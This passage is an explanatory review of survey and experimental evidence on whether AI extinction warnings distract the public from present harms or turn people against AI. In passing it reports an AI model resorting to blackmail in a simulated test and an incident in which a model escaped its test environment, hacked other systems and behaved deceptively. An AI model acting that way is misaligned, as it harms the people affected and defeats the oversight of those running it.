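# Do warnings of AI extinction make people distrust all AI? The survey evidence

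## What is claimed about extinction warnings, and what would show it

An extinction warning says that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it. Most such warnings concern superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks, rather than the chatbots and image generators people use now. A few philosophers and computer scientists had worried about this for decades, but the wider public heard of it mainly from 2023 on. In March of that year, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter asking for a temporary halt to AI development. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said he had left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. That same month, more than 100 AI professors joined company executives in signing a statement that called the risk of extinction a global priority. Some later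 warnings have been blunter. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned that month from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

Critics make two claims about how extinction warnings affect the public. The distraction claim is that the warnings draw attention away from present harms, meaning damage AI already does or is close to doing, such as bias, misinformation, job loss and harm to children. The backlash claim is that the warnings turn people against AI as a whole, including uses unrelated to superintelligence, as critics say earlier scares did with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Both are claims about cause and effect, so researchers can test them.

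### The distraction claim

The best-known statement of this claim is a June 2023 editorial in the science journal Nature, headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors argued that talk of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which brings investment to tech firms and weakens the case for regulating them. They also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. A month earlier, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had made a similar argument in reply to Hinton. They said that experts had been warning about AI's present risks for years and that those risks deserved the attention.

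*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects other versions of the claim. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards the extinction story as a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that it takes the focus away from "things that are really important right now". Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, also wanted full attention on current problems. His view counts slightly against the theory that extinction talk serves the tech firms, since he spoke for one of the largest.

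Swoboda and colleagues then rebuilt the argument as explicit premises. Talk of existential risk, it runs, has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets tech executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, it lets companies frame the debate around the future, and it leads politicians to write laws for future systems. If it has those effects, it distracts from real harms today. The weak point is causation. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the paper's authors found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. (One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so they are not neutral, though the point about ChatGPT holds whoever makes it.)

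All four effects concern investors, executives and lawmakers. Claims about ordinary people are rarer and usually made in passing. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a press release about a paper by academic ethicists, says plainly that doomsday projections, and the reporters who invite them, do the public a disservice by taking its focus away. This claim assumes that people have a limited capacity for worry, so that someone who worries more about extinction will worry less about biased hiring software. A survey can test that assumption but not whether extinction talk feeds an arms race, and Nature's editors could be wrong about the public's attention and still right about the arms race.

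Defenders of the warnings usually reply that people can care about both. Brauner and Chan (2023) made this reply in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, as did the philosopher Huw Price in a direct answer to Nature. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argued from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He added that good regulation has to deal with short-term and long-term risks together, though he granted that time and money are finite. This reply is about what people ought to do, while the critics' claim is about what people do when they hear the warning. Price's argument could be right and the public could still drop one worry when it picks up another.

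### The backlash claim

The most careful version of the claim comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought extinction warnings to a wide readership. He told UnHerd in November 2023 that he had begun to worry that society would overreact. AI might become "so stigmatised" that nobody could say anything positive about it, and something close to a permanent ban might follow. He thought a ban would be a tragedy because he believed every path to a really good future requires superintelligence. He considered a ban unlikely, though less so than a year earlier, and still wanted slightly more concern about AI than there was. Some commentators nevertheless presented him as having changed sides.

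Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that has long warned of extinction, replied that overshooting is a real risk but a far smaller one than doing too little. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a response on the forum LessWrong that quotes him, makes a more useful objection. It argues that Bostrom's worry conflates concern about extinction with a general fear of AI, as if nobody could raise the first without raising the second. The post offers Bostrom's own career as a counterexample, claiming that without him there would be much less concern about extinction but only a little less dislike of AI in general. That may be right, but it is a guess with no data behind it.

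Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less guarded on a podcast in January 2026. He said that respected people had done "a lot of damage" with what he called a doomer narrative, which he thinks doesn't help the industry, society or governments, according to Tom's Hardware. Slashdot also quoted him as conceding that it is "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely. Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, reported a later interview in which he gave an example of the damage. He fears that graduates will stay out of software engineering just when the United States needs more engineers. If that happens, forecasts about jobs are a more likely cause than forecasts about extinction, but Huang grouped the two with threats to democracy and called them all "ridiculous". His company sells chips for AI, and Axios noted his interest in a hopeful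 story about the technology.

David Sacks made the strongest causal claim while he was President Trump's AI and crypto czar. Roytburg's *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025) reported his argument in November 2025 that distrust of AI isn't organic and that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors had manufactured it. Two months later, according to Fortune (2026), he was equating calls for better safety infrastructure with giving up the race for AI dominance. By March 2026 he was instead blaming the heads of AI companies for "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) listed the remarks he had in mind, which hardly mentioned extinction and were about lost white-collar jobs, severe social disruption and the possibility that a chatbot is conscious.

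The same blurring appears in what others have said. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley and at Inria in Paris, said in an October 2026 interview that talk of superintelligence becomes "very, very harmful" to technological development, among other things, once it is the dominant discourse (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He didn't say how the harm comes about. Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter to his readers, that overblown fears stifled nuclear power and could do the same to AI. But he doesn't think extinction warnings will be the cause. Citing a large British study of alarming messages, he wrote that the extinction argument had largely failed and that messages about warfare, the environment, jobs and children work better.

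Before anyone can test the backlash claim, it has to be narrowed to the effect of the extinction warning, apart from everything else people hear about AI.

### The possible results

Suppose a group of people reads an extinction warning and a similar group doesn't. Researchers then ask both groups how concerned they are about extinction and about several present harms, and what they think of AI that has nothing to do with superintelligence, such as software that helps doctors read scans.

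| Result | Concern about extinction | Concern about present harms | Opinion of other kinds of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Displacement | Rises | Falls | Either way |
| Addition | Rises | Stays level or rises | Either way |
| Spillover | Either way | Either way | Worsens |

Displacement would support the distraction claim as it applies to the public, and addition would count against it. Spillover would be a small-scale version of what the backlash claim predicts. It can occur with either displacement or addition, because it concerns different survey answers.

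Survey results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. If respondents must pick their single greatest worry, extinction can rise only if another worry falls, so the survey will find displacement even among people who are as troubled by misinformation as they were before. Rating each harm separately avoids this. Questions about "AI" in general are also hard to interpret. *An AI hate wave is here* (Axios, 2026) reports that over 70% of Americans told an Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026 that AI is advancing too quickly. Some of them may dislike AI altogether, while others may use it every day and fear only where it is heading. A warning that raised this number might have caused spillover or just persuaded people of what it said. Questions about particular uses can separate the two. They are also better questions because support varies widely between applications, according to *What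 Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the survey literature by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025).

### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, a computer randomly chooses which message each respondent sees. Suppose 1,000 people read a short extinction warning and another 1,000, the control group, read a neutral text about the history of calculators. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in age, politics, job worries and prior opinion of AI, apart from small chance differences. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the warning caused the difference.

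Everyone answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 means "extremely concerned" or, for the last item, "strongly agree".

| Invented item | Control average | Warned average | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern that AI causes extinction | 3.40 | 3.90 | +0.50 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| Concern about biased AI decisions | 5.10 | 5.08 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| "AI does more harm than good" | 4.00 | 4.20 | +0.20 | 0.06 to 0.34 |

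Papers usually report the difference as a coefficient, which comes from an equation of this kind:

answer = *a* + *b* × *W* + individual variation

*W* is 1 for a person who read the warning and 0 for a person who didn't. For the last item, the control average, *a*, is 4.00 and the coefficient, *b*, is 0.20, so the warning raised the average answer by a fifth of a step on a seven-step scale. The coefficient would be the same if one reader in five moved up a step and the rest didn't move, or if 30% moved up a step and 10% moved down a step.

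The confidence interval shows how far chance could have distorted the figure. If researchers repeated the survey many times with fresh samples and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference. The interval is narrower when there are more respondents and when their answers vary less (the invented answers have a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of 1.6). When the interval excludes zero, as it does for the last item, chance is a poor explanation of the difference. A wide interval around zero would show only that the survey was too small. The interval for biased decisions also includes zero, but it is narrow enough to rule out any fall larger than about 0.16 of a step, so it is decent evidence against displacement on that item.

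*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI and found a median of 607 participants. If the invented example had 607 people split into two groups, the interval around 0.20 would run from −0.05 to 0.45 and would no longer exclude zero. The review also found that 14 of the 44 papers claimed representative samples and used the term inconsistently. An unrepresentative sample is less of a problem for an experiment than for a poll, because random assignment keeps the comparison fair within the sample, although the effect on the whole country may be larger or smaller.

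The invented case therefore shows both addition and a little spillover. Whether 0.20 of a step amounts to a backlash is a matter of judgement, and the effect might fade by the following week. Most respondents will also have come across extinction warnings long before the survey, so this kind of experiment measures the effect of one more warning rather than three years of them.

An ordinary poll can't show whether fear of extinction makes people distrust AI, because other explanations would produce the same result. If a poll found that 70% of people who fear extinction distrust AI, compared with 40% of everyone else, the fear might have caused the distrust. But people who already disliked AI might be more willing to believe that it will kill them, or a third factor, such as a lost job or a gloomy temperament, might have caused both.

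Sacks's evidence has this defect. He pointed out that 83% of respondents in China think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, against 39% in the United States, and he attributed the gap to "propaganda money". That inference holds only if the two countries are alike in everything else that shapes opinion of AI, from the job market to what people feel free to tell a pollster. Trends over time have the same problem. YouGov's figure for negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. Extinction warnings spread in those years, but so did the technology and the worries about jobs, electricity bills and inequality that Axios gave as the reasons for the backlash. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied to Sacks in Roytburg's article that most people fear cheating, bias and job loss, not what the donors warn of. That is evidence against Sacks only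 if people can correctly report where their fears came from.

### Distrust of AI, of AI companies and of government

"Distrust of AI" can mean at least three things: thinking that the technology does more harm than good, that the companies building it are reckless or dishonest, or that the government is not up to regulating it. Dreksler and colleagues found that American and British sentiment about AI itself is mixed, with some leaning towards concern, while trust in tech companies to govern themselves is low to middling and general trust in governments is often not high either. The same people mostly want careful management and regulation. Renbarger (2026), in *US Public Opinion Is Shifting Hard Against AI*, looked at 13 polls and found both fear for jobs and distrust of the government as a regulator.

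An extinction warning could change one of these attitudes without changing the others. A reader who believes Coxon's warning has an obvious reason to think worse of AI companies, which he says are building something that their own staff think could kill everyone. The warning gives that reader no reason to think worse of translation software or a program that finds tumours. The same reader may want stricter laws while doubting that Congress can write them. A warning from a chief executive might raise trust in the company if people think the executive is being candid, or lower it if they think the warning is salesmanship.

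A fall in trust in AI companies is therefore not spillover, and researchers can't separate the two using a single "trust in AI" score. Distrust of the companies could still lead people to refuse their products, including harmless ones. To test for this, researchers could describe the same medical tool to two random groups, telling one that a large AI company made it and the other that a public hospital did. If an extinction warning lowers opinion of the company's tool but not of the hospital's, people have turned against the companies and not the technology.

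## Do extinction warnings change what people believe about the risk?

An extinction warning is unlikely to turn anyone against AI if nobody believes it, so the first step in testing the backlash claim is to check whether people believe such warnings.

### Experiments with written warnings

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article about AI risk. She did the work over a single summer, in 2023 or later, since she modelled some of her questions on polls from that year.

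All three articles argued that AI is advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses them or because they get out of control. The fear article dealt only with the risks, the hope article concentrated on promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article began with fear and ended with hope. Afterwards everyone rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high) and estimated how likely a disaster was within five and ten years.

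The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among readers of the fear article, 9% gave the risk of extinction the top rating of 7, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to choose a 1. Reading the fear article therefore changed a fair number of minds, but most of its readers still rated the risk below the maximum.

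Roniger also asked readers what they had felt and how credible they found the article. She concluded that the fear article's effect came mostly from the fear it caused, and was partly offset because readers found that article less believable. This conclusion is less certain than the main result because only the articles were randomly assigned. People who already thought AI was dangerous may have been quicker to feel afraid.

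The articles also affected what people wanted done. Roniger asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, and all three groups of readers supported it more than the control group did. Support was highest after the hope article, though the differences between the articles could be due to chance. Frightened readers supported the agency more, but readers of the hope article were more confident that regulation would work. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt hopeful supported the pause less. Wanting this kind of pause is very different from rejecting AI, and Roniger reports no results on people's opinions of AI's benefits or its everyday uses.

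She asks people to interpret her results with caution because it was her first study of this kind, she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and she had trouble choosing between statistical methods. Testing many outcomes makes it more likely that some of the differences are flukes, although the effect on perceived extinction risk appeared on every measure she used. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that she used only one article per emotion, so some other property of the articles could explain why their effects differed. This problem affects the ranking of the articles more than the finding that warnings raise perceived risk, which Hoes and Gilardi also found in a larger experiment.

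A more recent study by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions. For this, 718 Americans read neutral texts. To check that reading could shift opinions at all, the researchers also gave 97 people what they called a Doomsday packet, which contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about Hinton leaving Google and a report of an AI model resorting to blackmail in a simulated test. The fieldwork ran from January to May 2026.

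The packet made people think worse of AI's effect on society and lowered their confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence for these changes with Bayes factors, which express how many times more likely the data are if opinions changed than if they didn't. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. But the result was inconclusive for the belief closest to an extinction warning, that humans might lose control of AI.

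Readers' opinion of AI fell without clear evidence that their belief in the main danger had risen, which casts some doubt on the idea that belief has to come first. But the questionnaire alone may explain this result. Hou and colleagues used different statements about loss of control before and after the reading, which adds noise, while they repeated the same single question about society. They also compared the 97 readers with their own earlier answers, not with the people who read neutral texts. The packet mixed the threat of catastrophe with other concerns (the Hinton story included his worry that AI will flood the internet with false information), so it is unclear how much of the drop came from that threat.

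AI experts' beliefs may be harder to change. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts, mostly academics, and randomly assigned each to one of four readings. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) One reading was an ordinary WIRED article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. The others were warnings by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, by Bill Joy, whose essay is largely about other technologies, and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described a vivid near-future scenario. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

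Their answers shifted slightly towards concern, but by too little to rule out chance. Field suggests that experts hold settled worldviews, with some seeing AI as a tool people can control and others as an agent they can't. That may be true, but this experiment was too small to provide much evidence against it. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small and answers this varied, the difference between two groups' averages is uncertain by about 0.7 of a step either way on a five-step scale. Looking at each person's change reduces that uncertainty somewhat, but the experiment could still have missed the modest effect one would expect from a short excerpt.

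### A talk at Harvard

The audience at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026 had much longer to consider the argument. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case he and Eliezer Yudkowsky make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed.

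About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times. Of the others, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. How much people already knew made a large difference:

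| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing about the subject.) The drop among experts comes from two people, so it means little. The pattern in the other rows is more persuasive, particularly because the groups started with similar estimates.

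The event is still weak evidence about the public. The audience chose to attend an event about a book with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and they already put the risk at about 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16%. There was no control group, so the rise could partly reflect pressure to agree with a speaker who had just argued for a high number, even though the poll was anonymous. If newcomers feel that pressure more, that would help explain the results in the table. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who answered both. Soares, whose argument was being tested, is also a co-author of the paper. Kestin and Soares did not ask about AI in general, so listeners who raised their estimate of extinction risk may not have changed their view of medical software.

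Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reported much larger numbers from a pilot experiment. After an average of three minutes with educational material about catastrophic risks, 79% of participants said they had become more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But the participants were judging their own change of mind. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares compared answers from before and after an hour of argument and found that only a third of the audience had raised their estimates. The groups and questions differed, but people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher wants.

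### Belief and the will to act

People may believe a warning and still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise the public and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Their main evidence is a test of 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

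The test used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw four of the messages, drawn at random, and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person did this 15 times, for a total of nearly 16,000 sets of choices, and each message appeared in about 3,500 of them. A message that people picked equally often as most likely and least likely would score around zero.

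Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last. The abstract overstates this slightly when it calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". It was worst or second worst for most groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

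This is consistent with Roniger's findings. She compared people who had read a warning with people who hadn't, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues compared warnings with one another. Their method made respondents choose among messages, so someone who found all 18 alarming could give the same answers as someone who found them all dull. They also note that about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Many people can therefore worry about extinction and still be more likely to sign a petition about their children than one about extinction.

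The test also doesn't measure distrust. A message might make someone distrust AI without leading them to contact their representative, or it might lead someone who likes AI to demand a safety law. If extinction is the theme that motivates people least, warnings about it are less likely to cause a mass backlash than warnings about jobs or children, but that is an inference from a ranking of one-sentence messages.

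Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score partly by arguing that reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Their own results also fit this explanation poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction remind people of death too, and those messages outperformed the ones about inequality. They also give a simpler explanation, that people respond to dangers they can picture in their own lives.

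The authors have a stake in which message campaigners choose. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The paper recommends campaigns aimed at audiences that Seismic's research had identified. But the authors believe the extinction argument, and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

### Why people reject the warning

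In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement on extinction that put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that year that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. To learn why people disagreed, its researchers put the statement to a new sample of 1,101 people and sorted the explanations of the 342 who rejected it, some of whom gave more than one reason. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives the results.

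| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection is to how high the statement ranks AI among other problems. Someone can think that AI might kill everyone one day and still put climate change first, as many of these respondents did. The wording encouraged such comparisons by naming two other frightening risks, and several people wrote that AI was nowhere near as serious as nuclear war. Their answers still lend some support to the assumption behind the distraction claim, that worries compete. But here people's existing worries reduced their concern about AI extinction, whereas critics fear that extinction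 warnings will reduce concern about existing problems. Younger people were more likely to say that other problems matter more (43.3%, against 27.8% of older people), although Rethink Priorities found this in an exploratory analysis and wants a larger study to confirm it.

Some of the people who cited AI's benefits disliked the pessimism and thought society should embrace the technology. They seem to have rejected the warning because they already thought well of AI, though Rethink Priorities points out that the reasons people give may be rationalisations. The sample was also young, with a median age of 30 among those who disagreed, and the researchers didn't weight it to match the country's population.

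Many of the objections were about the AI of 2023. One person wrote that Siri couldn't take dictation reliably, and others assumed that a program can do only what its programmers tell it to. By September 2026 polls were finding high fear, and focus groups that summer suggest one reason such objections may have weakened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it.

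The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The researchers report a "sizable persuasive effect" and say that dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

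Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives no figures. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, for example by adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not account for the whole effect. The firm was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules, and its script covered jobs, data centres and harm to children before it turned to catastrophe. Still, the result fits the objections that Rethink Priorities collected. An actual escape is evidence against the beliefs that AI isn't dangerous yet and that it will always obey its programmers, whereas a chief executive's warning doesn't answer either one.

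Participants in the July groups supported all six safety policies that Engagious described, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, found something similar in a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against federal attempts to block state AI laws. In their national sample, 69% of voters thought an AI company should be liable if its system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% thought so if its chatbot talked a depressed teenager into suicide. A voter can want a company to pay for a power plant shutdown without expecting one to happen, so support for AI safety laws is a poor measure of how many people believe the warnings.

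## Do warnings draw concern away from present harms?

Extinction warnings make people somewhat more worried about extinction, and the distraction claim is that they then worry less about other things. Psychologists have a theory that predicts this trade-off, although most of the research on it concerns climate change.

### The finite pool of worry

In a 1997 book chapter, the psychologist Elke Weber suggested that people have a limited capacity for worry, so becoming more worried about one danger makes them less worried about others. Psychologists now call this idea the finite pool of worry. If it holds for AI, an extinction warning should lower concern about present harms even if the warning never mentions them.

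In *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?*, Weber (2010) describes an experiment she and two colleagues ran with farmers in Argentina. The farmers made the same set of crop decisions in two scenarios, the second of which included a forecast of bad weather for the season. In each scenario, they rated their worry about the weather and climate, national politics, the cost of supplies and the price of crops from 0 to 10. Worry about the climate rose in the second scenario and worry about politics fell, although the political situation had not changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate.

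This is suggestive, but Weber mentions no group of farmers who answered twice without getting the forecast, so some of the fall in political worry might come from repeating the question. She also reports a fall only in worry about politics, not about either kind of price.

Weber's other evidence comes from polls. The share of Americans who called climate change a "very serious" problem fell from 47% in April 2008 to 35% in October 2009, after the financial crisis. She thinks worry about the economy replaced worry about the environment. But climate change was also becoming more partisan in those years, as she notes, and a poll can't separate the two explanations.

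The COVID-19 pandemic was a better test because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at the same time. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, when much of the country was still in lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change is, the answers didn't change detectably. On the fourth, about the danger to respondents and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked to choose the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. School climate strikes and the Australian wildfires took place between the two surveys and could have raised concern enough to hide a fall. Evensen and colleagues doubt this because the pandemic affected people far more directly.

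Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, studied worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China during the pandemic. As people became more worried about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change, but their worry about it didn't fall. The paper concludes that there may be a finite pool of attention but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Weber co-wrote the paper, which partly revises her own theory.

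Social media data support the claim about attention. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half once the pandemic began. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Americans' sharing of links about climate change on Facebook dropped by 80% in spring 2020, then recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* reports that Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh found a similar drop on Twitter and took it as support for the finite pool of worry. But people can stop tweeting about something that still worries them, so the data don't establish the drop in concern that the headline claims.

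The wider research is mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, cite evidence that climate concern fell slightly in Norway during the pandemic but rose in several other European countries. They also cite a large experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression lowered Europeans' support for climate policies, compared with a message about climate alone. That experiment is a reason not to dismiss the theory, because mentioning a new threat reduced support for action on an old one.

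Błaszczyk and Dyczek's own data suggest the opposite. They used a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023, during the war with Russia. Among people who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about suffering from climate-related weather, compared with 44% of those who reported the smallest effects. Anxious people may be more likely to report both large effects from the war and high worry about the weather, so this doesn't show that the war made anyone worry about the climate. But if worry were strictly limited, one would expect those most affected by the war to worry less about the weather.

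### Why a warning might add to other worries

*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes two competing predictions. Alarm about one danger may use up people's capacity for worry, which is the "finite pool of worry" idea, or it may spread and make other dangers seem worse, which psychologists call affect generalization.

Another reason to expect AI warnings to add to concern about present harms is that extinction and present harms have the same source. Farmers in Argentina learned nothing about politics from the forecast, but a person who reads that developers can't reliably control their AI systems learns something relevant to whether those systems will spread falsehoods or treat job applicants unfairly.

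Extinction warnings could still displace concern by comparison. Someone who has just read about the death of everyone on Earth may think a biased hiring program matters less, while still expecting it to be biased. A warning can also belittle other problems. In *Experimentally induced changes in authoritarian submission as a response to threat*, a text about terrorism slightly lowered how threatening people found COVID-19, but the text also dismissed the idea that COVID-19 was a prominent threat. An extinction warning that calls bias trivial might reduce concern about bias for the same reason, whether or not people have a limited capacity for worry.

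Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes an October 2025 survey for the website Clearer Thinking, in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and superintelligence ranked 13th. Every concern was positively correlated with every other, with an average correlation of 0.48 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so people who worried more about superintelligence also tended to worry more about bias and job losses. By contrast, the Argentine farmers who worried more about politics worried less about the climate.

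These correlations count against the idea that one part of the public fears extinction and another fears present harms. They are weaker evidence about whether a warning draws concern away from present harms. Each person could have a fixed capacity for worry, so that more worry about one risk leaves less for others, and all 16 concerns would still be positively correlated across the sample if some people's capacity were much larger than others'.

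The survey also asked participants how concerned they were about AI in general, before and after they saw all 16 concerns. At the start, 55% were highly concerned about its effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. The survey repeated the questions to measure any change, but Travis M. doesn't report how the answers changed. Even a clear rise would be weak evidence about displacement, because participants had read about every kind of harm, not just extinction.

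Travis M. reports a randomised comparison in which about half the participants saw a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the rest also saw a longer description with examples. The description of superintelligence ended by raising the possibility of "the end of all life on earth". Those who saw the longer descriptions were 0.14 points more concerned on average across the 16 items, a difference that chance could explain. Travis M. concludes that the extra information made no difference, but the survey is too small to show that. Judging by how widely the answers varied, the 95% confidence interval probably runs from about −0.04 to +0.32, so a modest rise in concern is quite possible.

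### Three experiments with headlines

To test whether extinction warnings draw concern away from other harms, researchers must show people a message about extinction alone and then ask about those other harms. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three such experiments with 10,800 people in total for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced each sample for gender and political ideology. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

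| Study | Date | Participants | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability (1 to 5) |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood and impact (1 to 10) |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability (1 to 5 and 1 to 10), likelihood and impact (1 to 10) |

Each study had four groups. One read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Another read five about present harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not style.

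Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1 they rated capability, or how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three measures.

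In Study 3, people in every group rated present harms well above existential risks on capability and likelihood, but rated the two about equally on impact. Hoes and Gilardi summarise this as people being "much more concerned" about present harms. It would be more exact to say that people think existential catastrophe is less likely but would matter about as much.

To test the distraction claim, the next table gives the difference between people who read the extinction headlines and the control group.

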